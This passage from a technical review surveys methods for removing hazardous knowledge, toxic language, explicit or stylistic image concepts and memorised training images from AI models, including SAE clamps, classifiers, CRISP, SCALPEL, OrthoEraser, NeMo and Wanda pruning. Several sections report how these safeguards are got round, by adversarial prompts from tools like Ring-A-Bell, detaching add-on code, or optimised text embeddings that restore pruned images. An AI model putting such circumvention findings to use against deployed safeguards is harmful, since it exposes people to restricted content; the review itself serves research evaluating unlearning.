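Refusal Clamp lowered the biology score of Gemma-2-2B from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. It pushes a refusal feature in the *negative* direction, which is a strange way to produce refusals, and in a small adversarial test the model produced gibberish. The method seems to disrupt the model's output when triggered more than it removes knowledge of biology. The RMU model also withstood the test, which Khoriaty and colleagues take as a sign that the test was too weak, because others have overcome established unlearning methods with enough effort.

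Even with a higher threshold, the decision to intervene is made separately for each token. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) object that a static clamp acts wherever a chosen feature is active, regardless of the rest of the text. Their "dynamic guardrails" make the intervention depend on that wider context. In principle, a single mention of a pathogen in a history essay would then not trigger it.

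By September 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, had replaced the feature edit with a classifier that decides whether to withhold the model's output. Their system, ARIA, tracks three numbers for each SAE feature as the model writes: how often it has been active, its highest activity, and its highest activity in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the user gets "I don't know"; otherwise, the model's output goes out unchanged. If the classifier misses a share m of the forget cases, and the worst possible leak has size L, the average leak is at most mL, assuming that "I don't know" itself leaks nothing. Likewise, the rate of false alarms bounds the loss of useful answers.

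ARIA scored 0.00% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with both of the small models tested. A model that simply lacked the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. ARIA scored lower because "I don't know" never matches a listed option, and the zero indicates that its classifier flagged essentially every question the model would have got right. Both models began at only 32% to 33%, so they had little cybersecurity knowledge to block. TOFU, a separate benchmark about invented authors, uses a statistical test to compare the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, and a perfect match scores 100%. ARIA scored 0.01%, below the 1.4% to 3.7% of methods that retrain the weights, so although it blocks answers well, it does not make a model behave as if it had never learned the material.

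Li, Duan and colleagues also traced some false alarms to individual features. One activated on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget data. If the classifier partly detects the style of exam answers, some of its success on exam questions might not carry over to ordinary conversation.

### Writing the suppression into the weights

Clamps and classifiers are extra code around an unchanged model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore think SAE clamping suits only models with closed weights. Two other methods from 2025 use SAE features to guide further training, so that the suppression is stored in the weights.

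The first builds on RMU, which trains a model to turn hazardous text into a random vector. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, restrict where that vector can point. They compare each feature's mean squared activity on hazardous text with that on ordinary text. The directions of the features most tied to the hazardous topic span a "relevant" subspace, with projection matrix P. The directions of the features least active on hazardous text span an "irrelevant" one, with projection matrix Q. From a random vector r, the method computes a target

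t = γ · Qr / ‖Qr‖

where γ sets its length. Training then proceeds as in RMU, with t as the target for hazardous text. It also penalises the size of (I − P)δ, the part of each weight change δ that lies outside the relevant subspace.

Gemma-2-2B-IT's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 37.6% to 23.9%, slightly below guessing, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points. RMU lowered the cybersecurity score to 27.1%. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all the topic's directions, but their procedure doesn't ensure this because it computes the two subspaces separately and SAE directions overlap.

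They also rewrote the test questions in four styles without changing the models. The new model scored 25% or lower on all four sets. A model with one cybersecurity feature steered while it ran scored 29.9% on the original questions and between 33% and 42% on the rewritten ones. The unedited model's 37.6% falls within that range, so the steering may have suppressed very little in at least some styles.

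CRISP, from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, trains the model to keep the chosen features silent. It selects features that are active on many more tokens of hazardous text than of harmless text from the same field, and keeps those whose total activity is also much higher there. It then trains small add-on matrices, which is cheaper than retraining the whole model, to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

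- the activity of the chosen features on hazardous text, plus a multiple of the average activity of all features there
- the change in activations on harmless text
- the change in last-layer activations on 20 sentences about the field, which is meant to keep the writing fluent

CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%. The model's score on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, compared with 67.8% under RMU. The fluency of its writing about biology fell more, from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU, on a scale from 0 to 2.

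CRISP pushes features towards zero, which had not worked on the bat question. Two differences could explain its success. It works on several layers at once, and it changes the computations that produce the features, whereas a clamp subtracts their contribution afterwards. But the SAE stays fixed during training, and the objective only requires that certain features have low activations, so a model could still carry the same information in directions that those features don't capture. None of CRISP's six headline scores would detect this, and checking for it would take an audit of the model's internals or a retraining test.

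### Training an SAE for a narrow target

The methods so far use SAEs trained on general text, which contain many features for a subject as broad as biology. A request to forget one person is harder. Zehavi and colleagues blame the SAE's training objective. Suppose that an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one per concept. Let Eⱼ be the average squared length of part j and Cⱼ the share of it that the SAE captures. Then the reconstruction loss is

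Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

and an SAE gains more from capturing a little more of a large part than from capturing all of a tiny one. To see how small a target can be, they compared variances at one layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The three largest directions of background text had about 329 times the variance of the three largest directions left in the forget text after they had removed the background. The formula is an idealisation, as the paper acknowledges, and superposition implies that real concepts do overlap.

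Their remedy, SCALPEL, changes how the SAE learns. They worked with TOFU's invented authors and rewrote the facts about each author in many forms. An extra training term rewards the SAE for giving similar feature lists to tokens about the same author, and different lists to tokens from background text. They then select features that are much more active on the author than on the background, and subtract a multiple of their contribution:

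h′ = h − α Σ fⱼdⱼ

Setting α = 1 is plain ablation. Larger values push the feature's activation past zero by an amount proportional to its original strength, so weak activations are pushed only slightly past it.

Zehavi and colleagues tuned each method using the average probability of correct answers on material to keep, minus that on material to forget. On Qwen, an ordinary SAE scored 0.073, SCALPEL 0.526 and RMU 0.531. On a Gemma model, the ordinary SAE did better, at 0.313, and SCALPEL scored 0.517. The final tests on all three model families showed the same broad pattern as these tuning scores. Ablation with an SAE trained for the target, as in SCALPEL, was about as selective as RMU but did not surpass it. Zehavi and colleagues state that SCALPEL filters the knowledge and doesn't erase it from the weights.

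### Comparing the results

The table shows the WMDP results beside each paper's own RMU run. "General" is accuracy on MMLU or, for the two clamps, on four MMLU subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Model | Subject | Forget score | General | RMU: forget, general | Robustness tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp Prime | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 58.6 → 29.9 | 57.1 → 55.2 | 31.5, 58.3 | No |
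| Refusal Clamp | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 | 31.5, 58.3 | One preliminary test |
| Subspace projection | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Cybersecurity | 37.6 → 23.9 | 56.8 → 55.6 | 27.1, 56.0 | Rewritten questions |
| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 34.5, 59.5 | Not among its main scores |
| CRISP | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 55.3 → 29.7 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 27.8, 42.8 | Not among its main scores |
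| ARIA | Gemma-3-1B-IT | Cybersecurity | 32.2 → 0.0 | 35.9 → 34.5 | 25.7, 33.4 | Resampling, rewritten prompts, further training |
| ARIA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Cybersecurity | 32.8 → 0.0 | 36.0 → 35.5 | 28.2, 32.2 | Resampling, rewritten prompts, further training |

ARIA's forget score never rose above 0.25% in its robustness tests. All of those tests left the classifier attached, so they show that it is hard to bypass but not what the model would answer without it.

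The RMU column is a reason to discount small differences between methods. In one paper, RMU reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on biology questions to 31.5% with no loss on general questions, while in another it reduced biology accuracy to 27.8% with a 3.5-point general loss. The papers used different biology and general questions, but how each paper tuned RMU probably also matters. CRISP would seem to remove more biology knowledge than the first RMU run, but it seems to remove less than the second, with fewer side effects.

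### Neurons for toxic text

Researchers had also suppressed toxic language by intervening directly on neurons, without an SAE. Toxicity is partly a matter of style, so a model can become less toxic without losing any facts.

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked for "expert" neurons, whose activity separates toxic sentences from harmless ones. They scored each neuron by its AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates it more than a random harmless one does. For every neuron above 0.5, the level of chance, they multiplied its output by

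2(1 − AUROC)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20%. Only a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, has its output reduced to zero. This gradual scale avoids an arbitrary cutoff between neurons to delete and neurons to keep.

The method reduced toxic output by a factor of up to 2.2 on models with 1.5 billion to 40 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 0.72 in the best case. A 2.2-fold reduction still leaves about 45% of the toxic output. That reduction is useful for making a chatbot less offensive, but it would be a poor result for removing weapons knowledge.

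In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects the same units. They first found units in GPT-2 medium's MLP blocks that promote toxic words, then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, to prefer the harmless one. The model became much less toxic, but the toxic units' weights hardly changed. Small changes across the network had shifted its activations so that these units were less active. The team concluded that training had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it, and they could make the model toxic again.

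Lee's result concerns training, so it isn't direct evidence against ablation. If anything, it is a reason to want ablation, since ordinary safety training can leave the units responsible for toxic output intact. But it also shows that a network's behavior can change greatly while those units remain, so a fall in toxic output is weak evidence about what has happened to them.

### What stronger suppression costs

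Most of these methods have an adjustable setting, such as the clamp value or the number of features, and a stronger setting increases forgetting but weakens other abilities. The steered model that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline is an unusually stark example. They added a multiple of a single feature's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B-IT, using a feature tied to cyber threats. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

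| Intervention | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| Steering at −200 | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Steering at −500 | 27.13% | 25.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |

Steering at −200 removed 61% of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing on cybersecurity, and 66% of that advantage on MMLU. The edit was therefore not selective, even though the feature had a sensible label and cybersecurity accuracy fell as intended.

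Part of the damage probably comes from how the team applied the edit. As they describe it, the steering adds the vector whether or not the feature is active, so it would disturb the model's answer to a maths problem as much as its answer to a question about malware. Clamp Prime used a value of −300 but acted only when a biology feature was active, and it lowered the score on its general questions by about 2 points. The choice of layer may have contributed too. Wang and colleagues tried six layers and picked the one where steering lowered the cybersecurity score most, but steering that breaks the model would also lower that score, so this method could select a layer where that happens.

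At −500, the steered model and RMU's model get the same cybersecurity score to two decimal places. But the steered model scores no better than chance on any subject, including cybersecurity, while RMU's model still answers 56% of MMLU questions correctly.

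## Ablating concept neurons in image generators

Ablation is easier to check in an image generator than in a language model, because a tester can see whether the picture contains the restricted content. Image generators also offer more places to intervene. One part of a text-to-image model processes the prompt and another produces the picture, so an ablation can break the link between a word and an image without changing the model's ability to generate images.

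### Where to cut

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of open models. Its text encoder runs once, before the image begins to form, and *cross-attention* layers bring the encoder's output into the denoising network at every step. Feed-forward layers are the same kind of block as a language model's MLPs.

An edit to the text encoder can stop a request from reaching the denoising network, but the network can still generate the concept. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt and amplified SAE features inside one cross-attention block. Recognisable artistic styles appeared, so the layers after that block could produce a style without a prompt for it. *SAEmnesia* (2025) warns that editing only the text encoder may not be enough, especially against prompts designed to get around the edit.

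An edit to a cross-attention block acts at every denoising step and closer to the image output than an edit to the text encoder. But the prompt also enters through other blocks, which may still supply the concept removed from the edited one. In newer models, a third place to remove units is the small feed-forward or projection layer between the text encoder and the network that produces the image. Removing units there works much like removing them from the text encoder, except that swapping in a different text encoder does not undo it.

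### The single neuron

He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, claim that one neuron can be responsible for harmful images. Their "neuron" is a feature in a sparse autoencoder that they trained on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, not a neuron in Stable Diffusion itself. For nudity, it is feature 2755 of 3,072. The feature is a direction in the model's representation of the prompt, and they leave the denoising network unchanged.

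To find the feature, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts that described the same scene with and without nudity. They kept the features that were active only on the explicit versions, and ranked them by how often and how strongly they were active. The edit to the text vector h is

h′ = h − λ Σ zⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the chosen features, dⱼ is a feature's direction, and zⱼ is its activity on a list of nine words and phrases for nudity. For the main test λ was 0.8. As the formula stands, the amount subtracted depends on the word list and not on the user's prompt, so the edit shifts every prompt by the same distance, including prompts on which the feature is silent. This did little damage. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.34 to 30.97 on ordinary captions.

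The main test used I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet, a detector that counts exposed body parts. Detections fell from 646 to 25 when one feature was ablated, 23 with ten and 17 with twenty. However, 342 of the original 646 were feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the count fell from 304 to 7 with one feature, 10 with ten and 8 with twenty. Ablating more features removed some more bellies and armpits but no more of the explicit content. This is decent support for the claim that ablating one feature achieves most of the reduction on these prompts.

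The result has two weaknesses. He and colleagues trained the SAE partly on I2P, so its dictionary had been fitted to the test prompts. On 151 prompts that an automated search had selected for getting past safeguards, the edited model still produced nudity 42.6% of the time, down from 98.7%. Most ordinary requests for nudity depend on the feature, but the model can evidently produce nudity without it.

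Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. The share of images flagged on I2P's violence prompts fell from 40.1% to 17.7%. Violence is a broader concept, and the search covered only part of it. The word list was "violence, blood, bleeding", and all five of the example pairs that He and colleagues print involve blood. A feature found this way may barely activate on a prompt about a fistfight. The detector was also different. Q16, the classifier used for violence, flags inappropriate images in general, so some of the images still flagged may not be violent. The gap between nudity and violence therefore can't be attributed to breadth alone.

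### Sparing the neighbours

Because SAE directions overlap, subtracting one feature disturbs others. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, tried to prevent this in the same Stable Diffusion model. They subtracted the combined contribution d of the features linked to nudity, ran the SAE's encoder again, and noted which other features had changed most. They then protected the space that those "coupled" features span. If P is the projection onto that space, the edit is

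h′ = h − 3(I − P)d

The edit keeps the part of d that lies in the protected space and subtracts three times the rest. With a factor below 3, some explicit content remained visible. Where d does not overlap the protected space, its contribution becomes −2d. The edit therefore reverses the features, as the negative clamps on language models do, rather than just switching them off.

Suppressing the features at layer 10 reduced detections from 646 to 5. Suppressing the same number of random features left 598, so not just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. The method was less effective at layers 9 and 3, where it left 17 and 24 detections respectively.

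OrthoEraser also kept images from ordinary prompts much closer to the unedited model's than plain suppression without the projection did, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.15 against 16.64. But the plain suppression results exactly match He and colleagues' twenty-feature results on detections, CLIP score and FID. If the OrthoEraser team took the numbers from that earlier paper, the two edits differed in layer and strength as well as in the projection, so the projection may not account for the whole difference.

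### What amplification can establish

The team also increased the activity of the selected features, and detections rose from 646 to 691. They describe the features as "critical switches controlling sensitive information". The rise supports a causal link, as forcing door channels on did in the GAN experiment, but it doesn't show that the content depends on these features.

Suppose that a picture is explicit whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a comes from the selected features and b from everything else in the model. Here are three invented prompts:

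| Prompt | a | b | Unedited | a doubled | a set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | explicit | explicit | safe |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | safe | explicit | safe |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | explicit | explicit | explicit |

Doubling a makes prompt 2 explicit, which proves that the features influence the outcome but doesn't show whether prompts like the third exist. Ablation is the more informative test, but it can only find prompts of the third kind if the test set contains some, and I2P apparently contains few. With OrthoEraser, the model still produced nudity 34.6% of the time on the 151 automatically selected prompts, either through features that the team did not select or through the directions that the edit deliberately protects.

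The empty-prompt experiment is a stronger use of amplification because Cywiński and Deja got styles to appear without any request, whereas OrthoEraser's 45 extra detections came from prompts that already tended to produce nudity. It is more convincing evidence that the amplified features can start a style, but it doesn't show whether a style can appear without them.

### Styles and dogs inside the denoising network

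Cywiński and Deja tested removal on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. It includes classifiers that recognise them and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to draw them all. They trained one SAE for styles and another for objects, each on activations from a different cross-attention block across all 50 denoising steps. They scored each feature by its share of the total activity on images of the target, minus its share on other images. At each step, wherever a selected feature was more active than average, they multiplied its activity by a negative number.

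A single feature at each step was enough to remove a style. The classifier failed to recognise the target style in 96.8% of images, while it still recognised other styles 98.7% of the time and objects 98.1%. Removing an object took about two features on average and worked less well. The classifier missed the target object in 84.2% of images, and its recognition of the images' styles fell to 76.8%. A multiplier of −1 worked for every style, but tuning selected multipliers between −5 and −30 for 16 of the 20 objects. The two SAEs may scale their activations differently, so these multipliers are only a rough guide to how much stronger the intervention had to be for objects.

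A cruder experiment avoids that problem because it doesn't involve an SAE. The team replaced whole cross-attention blocks, one at a time, with a pass-through. Replacing the block they had chosen for styles almost removed the style. Replacing the block they had chosen for objects degraded the objects more than any other replacement did, but they were still visible. The model could draw a recognisable object without that block, so no set of features within it could have carried the whole object.

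Both SAEs also left 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Cywiński and Deja add this reconstruction error back after each edit, and it may carry traces of the concept. The SAEs work best on what they were trained on. An SAE trained on half of the styles gave 99.8% removal of those styles but only 51% removal of the others.

A direct test with a different kind of unit found a similar split between styles and objects. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, looked for "concept neurons" in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They define a concept neuron as a single weight for which the CLIP score, a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, has an unusually large gradient. Switching off the 23 they found for Van Gogh removed his style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as one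 of a realistic man. Switching off all 14 they found for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

Their explanation is that the Van Gogh neurons also carried other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network. The evidence is weak because they show example pictures without counts and report no control with random weights. It is also unclear how much they switched off, because they define a neuron as a weight but describe setting the neurons' activations to zero, and a weight has no activation.

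The side effects probably occur because a weight set to zero is missing for every prompt. SAeUron makes edits only where the style's feature is strongly active, so it has little effect on a prompt for a realistic photograph. That would explain why SAeUron could remove a style with almost no change to other images while zeroing weights could not, even though both methods targeted cross-attention.

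The failure with dogs has at least two possible explanations. Mansi and colleagues' explanation is that other parts of the network can draw a dog without the 14 neurons. Alternatively, the ablation may have removed too few neurons or suppressed them too weakly. A lower threshold would have selected more neurons, but the team doesn't report trying one for dogs. Zeroing is also mild compared with what worked elsewhere, since Cywiński and Deja's tuned setting for dogs was −15. The pass-through experiment favours the first explanation, but successful suppression at −15 would fit either, because a reversed feature can also cancel a contribution from elsewhere. Mansi and colleagues concluded that ablation was not enough and then fine-tuned the model, selecting the neurons again at every step.

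They also retested SAeUron on nudity. It cut the nudity rate on I2P from 17.9% to 2.4%, but the rate was still 45.7% on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a tool that generates prompts to get past safeguards. He and colleagues' text-encoder edit reduced the rate to 6.3% on prompts from the same tool. Both teams' unedited models started at about 83%. The teams used different model versions and may have set the detector differently, but the results are some evidence against a general rule that edits deeper in the network are harder to get around.

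### Replacing a layer

The difference between styles and objects may depend on where the model is edited. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replaced the layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model with a *transcoder*. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to produce a layer's output from its input, using many features, only 32 of which are active at a time. Their method, BLOCK, finds the features active on the words for a concept and rewrites those features' output directions so that the words produce nearly the same output as an empty token.

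The transcoder replaces the original layer, so there is no reconstruction error to add back and no information bypasses the features. But the model then runs on an approximation of the old layer for every prompt. The team calls the removal permanent even for people who have the weights, because no add-on remains to detach. That claim applies only to this one layer, and BLOCK doesn't alter any of the layers that produce the image.

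They tested it on SD3.5 and Flux, which are diffusion models, and on two sizes of Infinity, which builds an image by predicting its parts in sequence, from coarse to fine. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, judged the styles. The paper scores removal as the share of images in which the classifier does *not* recognise the target, and reports separately how often it recognises concepts in unedited images. Putting the two together gives the share of images with a recognised concept before and after the edit:

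| Model | Styles, before → after | Objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 62.1% → 30.4% | 94.3% → 32.0% |
| Flux | 31.8% → 11.4% | 95.3% → 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% → 13.2% | 95.6% → 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% → 14.6% | 96.4% → 9.8% |

On all four models, text-side edits reduced objects by a larger proportion than styles, the reverse of what happened inside the denoising network. A likely reason is that a text-side edit only has to separate the word "dog" from the request, however widely the information needed to draw a dog is spread through the denoising network. If so, objects are harder to ablate than styles when the cuts are made in the denoising network, but there is no reason to expect the same of cuts in the part that handles the prompt.

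Nudity may have been easier to remove with text-side cuts for a related reason. It usually enters a prompt as a modifier, and the rest of the sentence still describes a complete picture without it. He and colleagues' pairs of prompts rely on this. They also tried guns and knives, which are objects, but they show only example images of these. On Flux, BLOCK reduced nudity detections from 605 to 153, a smaller proportional drop than either SAE method achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE, an older method that edits cross-attention weights directly, left 173.

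BLOCK's removal score for styles on Flux is 88.6%, but the "before" column implies that an unedited Flux would score 68.2%, because LLaVA usually doesn't recognise the style in its images. The two competing methods scored 66.5% and 67.4%, slightly below the unedited model. UnlearnCanvas's own style classifier recognised the style even less often, in only 2.1% of unedited Flux images, so Kumar and colleagues replaced it.

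Another problem arises when a classifier must choose from a fixed list of objects. When Cywiński and Deja tried prompts optimised to bring back a removed object, their removal score dropped sharply, yet the images they show still lack the object. They explain that nothing had replaced it, so the classifier, which had to name one of 20 objects, was close to guessing and sometimes named the removed one. The similarity between the images and the object's name supports their explanation, since it rose only from 0.233 to 0.240.

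The same scoring can also overstate a method's success, because any wrong label counts as a removal, even if the picture is ruined. Retention tests would not reveal this damage because they use other prompts. Mansi and colleagues ran a more suitable check on their fine-tuned model, with 300 prompts for various things painted in Van Gogh's style. The score for his style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, and the score for everything else in the prompt fell from 0.933 to 0.817. Much of the second drop came from flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted.

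## Memorised training images, where an early success was retested

A single training image is a much narrower target than a concept such as nudity or dogs. A developer who wants to stop a model copying one photograph of a car still wants it to draw cars. In 2024, two teams reported that they could stop such copying by removing a very small part of the network. One of the teams later retested both methods and found that the pruned models could still produce most of the images.

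### What counts as a copy

A diffusion model normally draws a different picture each time it starts from new random noise. For some prompts, it draws almost the same picture every time, and that picture is in its training data. Duplicated images and very specific captions both seem to encourage this. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, describe how such a prompt takes over. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the prompt p and once without it, and combines the two:

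ε̂ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z))

Here z is the current noisy image, and s sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. For memorised prompts, the difference in brackets is unusually large, so the prompt outweighs the starting noise and every run produces the same picture.

Developers usually collect training images from the internet without asking the owners. If a model generates a near-exact copy of one, the copy can therefore infringe copyright or expose a private picture such as a medical scan. Filters don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, and neither do clamps on a language model. This is a large part of the appeal of removing memorised images from the weights themselves.

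Researchers usually use a network called SSCD to compare outputs with training images, and they count a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a copy. The *memorisation rate* is the share of training images that the model copies in at least one of ten attempts.

Most experiments use 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, 112 produce verbatim copies, which match a training image almost pixel for pixel. The other 388 are "template" prompts, for which the model repeats only part of an image, such as a phone case whose pattern varies. SSCD compares whole images, so it misses much of the template copying. When Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, scored the foreground separately, the measured memorisation rate for template prompts rose from 7% to 14%. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, map which regions of a picture the model has memorised and direct corrections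 there while the image forms. The two 2024 papers instead describe attempts to locate the copying in the network.

### Cutting a few neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for memorisation in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt reaches the denoising network. Part of each layer computes "values", which carry each token's contribution to the image. A neuron here is one output of that computation, and ablation sets it to zero.

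Their method, NeMo, handles one memorised prompt at a time. It first needs a quick test for memorisation, so it runs a single denoising step from several different starting noises and compares the results. If they are very similar, the model is heading for the same picture whatever the noise. The cutoff is the average similarity for 50,000 ordinary prompts plus one standard deviation. The search then has two stages:

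1. For each neuron, compute z = (a − μ)/σ, where a is its activity on the memorised prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity on ordinary prompts. Switch off every neuron with z above 5 or below −5. If the test still detects memorisation, lower the threshold by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again.
2. Switch the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then singly. Drop from the list any that can return without bringing the memorisation back.

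The median list had 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Without the second stage, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. Ablating the listed neurons lowered the average similarity to the verbatim training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. For 28 verbatim prompts, ablating one neuron was enough. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed, even with 750 neurons ablated.

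Two of the neurons recurred across many images and accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A neuron associated with pictures of people in general is unlikely to store one particular portrait. Hintersdorf and colleagues caution that the neurons they found trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

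### Cutting one per cent of the weights

Chavhan and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and cut single weights in the second linear layer of each feed-forward block. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, which gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and ‖Hⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a group of memorised prompts. In each row of the weight matrix, they took the 1% of weights with the highest scores, and kept those that scored higher than they did on an empty prompt. They combined the lists from the first few denoising steps and set those weights to zero.

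They did this for ten groups of ten prompts. The lists from different groups overlapped heavily, and each of the ten pruned models copied less on the memorised prompts outside its own group. That is a better test than NeMo's, which used the same prompts to choose the neurons and to judge the result. They also trained the model on a dataset in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An established extraction method recovered 8 of those images before pruning and none afterwards.

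The team concluded from the overlap that memorisation is located in one compact part of the model. But a weight's magnitude, |Wᵢⱼ|, is the same for every prompt, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the prompt. The team also compared memorised prompts with an empty prompt rather than with ordinary ones, so some of the shared weights may be important for prompts in general.

### The retest

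All five NeMo authors also worked on *Finding Dori*, so this was partly a test of their own work. The researchers pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 by each method, then kept the weights fixed and varied only the *text embedding*, the set of vectors that the denoising network receives from the text encoder. They measured how many of the verbatim images the pruned model still produced from the usual prompts, and how many it produced from some other embedding. They then repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with 32 images that it had clearly memorised.

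| Model | Usual prompt: similarity | Usual prompt: images copied | Other embeddings: similarity | Other embeddings: images copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, unedited | 0.90 | 98% | – | – |
| 1.4, NeMo | 0.33 | 20% | 0.91 | 99% |
| 1.4, Wanda | 0.20 | 0% | 0.76 | 72% |
| 2.0, unedited | 0.77 | 100% | – | – |
| 2.0, NeMo | 0.23 | 6% | 0.87 | 100% |
| 2.0, Wanda | 0.09 | 0% | 0.70 | 53% |

With the usual prompts, both methods again looked successful, although version 1.4 could still reproduce a fifth of the images after NeMo was applied. With other embeddings, the model edited with NeMo copied the images as closely as the unedited model did.

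More pruning of the same kind helped in one case only. The team applied NeMo five times in a row, each time ablating the neurons that the newly found embeddings relied on. After every round, some other embedding still brought back at least 99% of the images. Wanda did better when it removed more weights, but image quality fell (a higher FID is worse):

| Weights pruned by Wanda | Images copied, other embeddings | FID |
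|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

The unedited model's FID is 14.4. At 10%, the damage was worst on subjects related to the memorised images, so the model may have stopped copying partly because it could no longer draw those subjects well.

### From the caption to the model

The argument that NeMo removes an image goes roughly like this:

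1. Before the ablation, the image's caption made the model produce it.
2. After the ablation, the caption no longer does, and ablating random neurons has almost no effect.
3. So the caption needed those neurons to produce the image.
4. So every input needs those neurons to produce the image.
5. So once the neurons are off, the image is gone.

The evidence supports the claim that the model needed these neurons to reproduce the image from its caption. It doesn't support the claim that this holds for every input, because NeMo chose the neurons by testing only the caption and stopped as soon as the caption no longer produced the image. The retest contradicts this broader claim. Even if the broader claim were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a model can hold information that no input brings out, as the toy network did when both its language neurons were ablated.

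A comparison in the NeMo paper should have raised doubts. Hintersdorf and colleagues added four random tokens to each memorised prompt and left the model unchanged. Similarity to the verbatim images fell to 0.09, the same as with NeMo. The unchanged model still contained the images, so we would expect a score of 0.09 when the link between a caption and its image is broken, whether or not anything else has changed.

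The pruned models may still be safe from people who can only enter text prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried an existing tool that searches for such prompts, and it recovered none of the images. One tool's failure is weak evidence about all possible prompts, but it does mean that the retest is stronger evidence against the claim that pruning removes the images than against the claim that it stops ordinary text from producing them. Supplying an embedding directly requires the model's weights and code, so pruning might be a useful layer of protection for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. It gives much less protection to a model that anyone can download, and it would not satisfy someone who asks for their picture to be deleted under the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law.

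### Could the right input produce any image?

One objection is that the embedding may have supplied the picture. An embedding for this model has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that the network produces has only 16,384, so the embedding has more than enough numbers to specify a picture that the model never learned.

Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a search can also find embeddings that reproduce images the model has not memorised. They took 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised and searched for twenty times as long as in the main experiment. The search reproduced all 100 with similarities above 0.7. An embedding that produces an image is therefore not enough to show memorisation, and the retest depends on how much less searching the memorised images need.

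Within the main experiment's limit, the model reproduced 99% of memorised images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda, but only 0% to 2% of non-memorised ones. Photographs typically needed about ten times the limit. Even images the model had generated from ordinary prompts, and so could certainly produce, needed about four times the limit. When the team restricted the embeddings to a smaller overall size than any real prompt was found to produce, memorised images still came back within the limit, while non-memorised ones needed 200 times as long.

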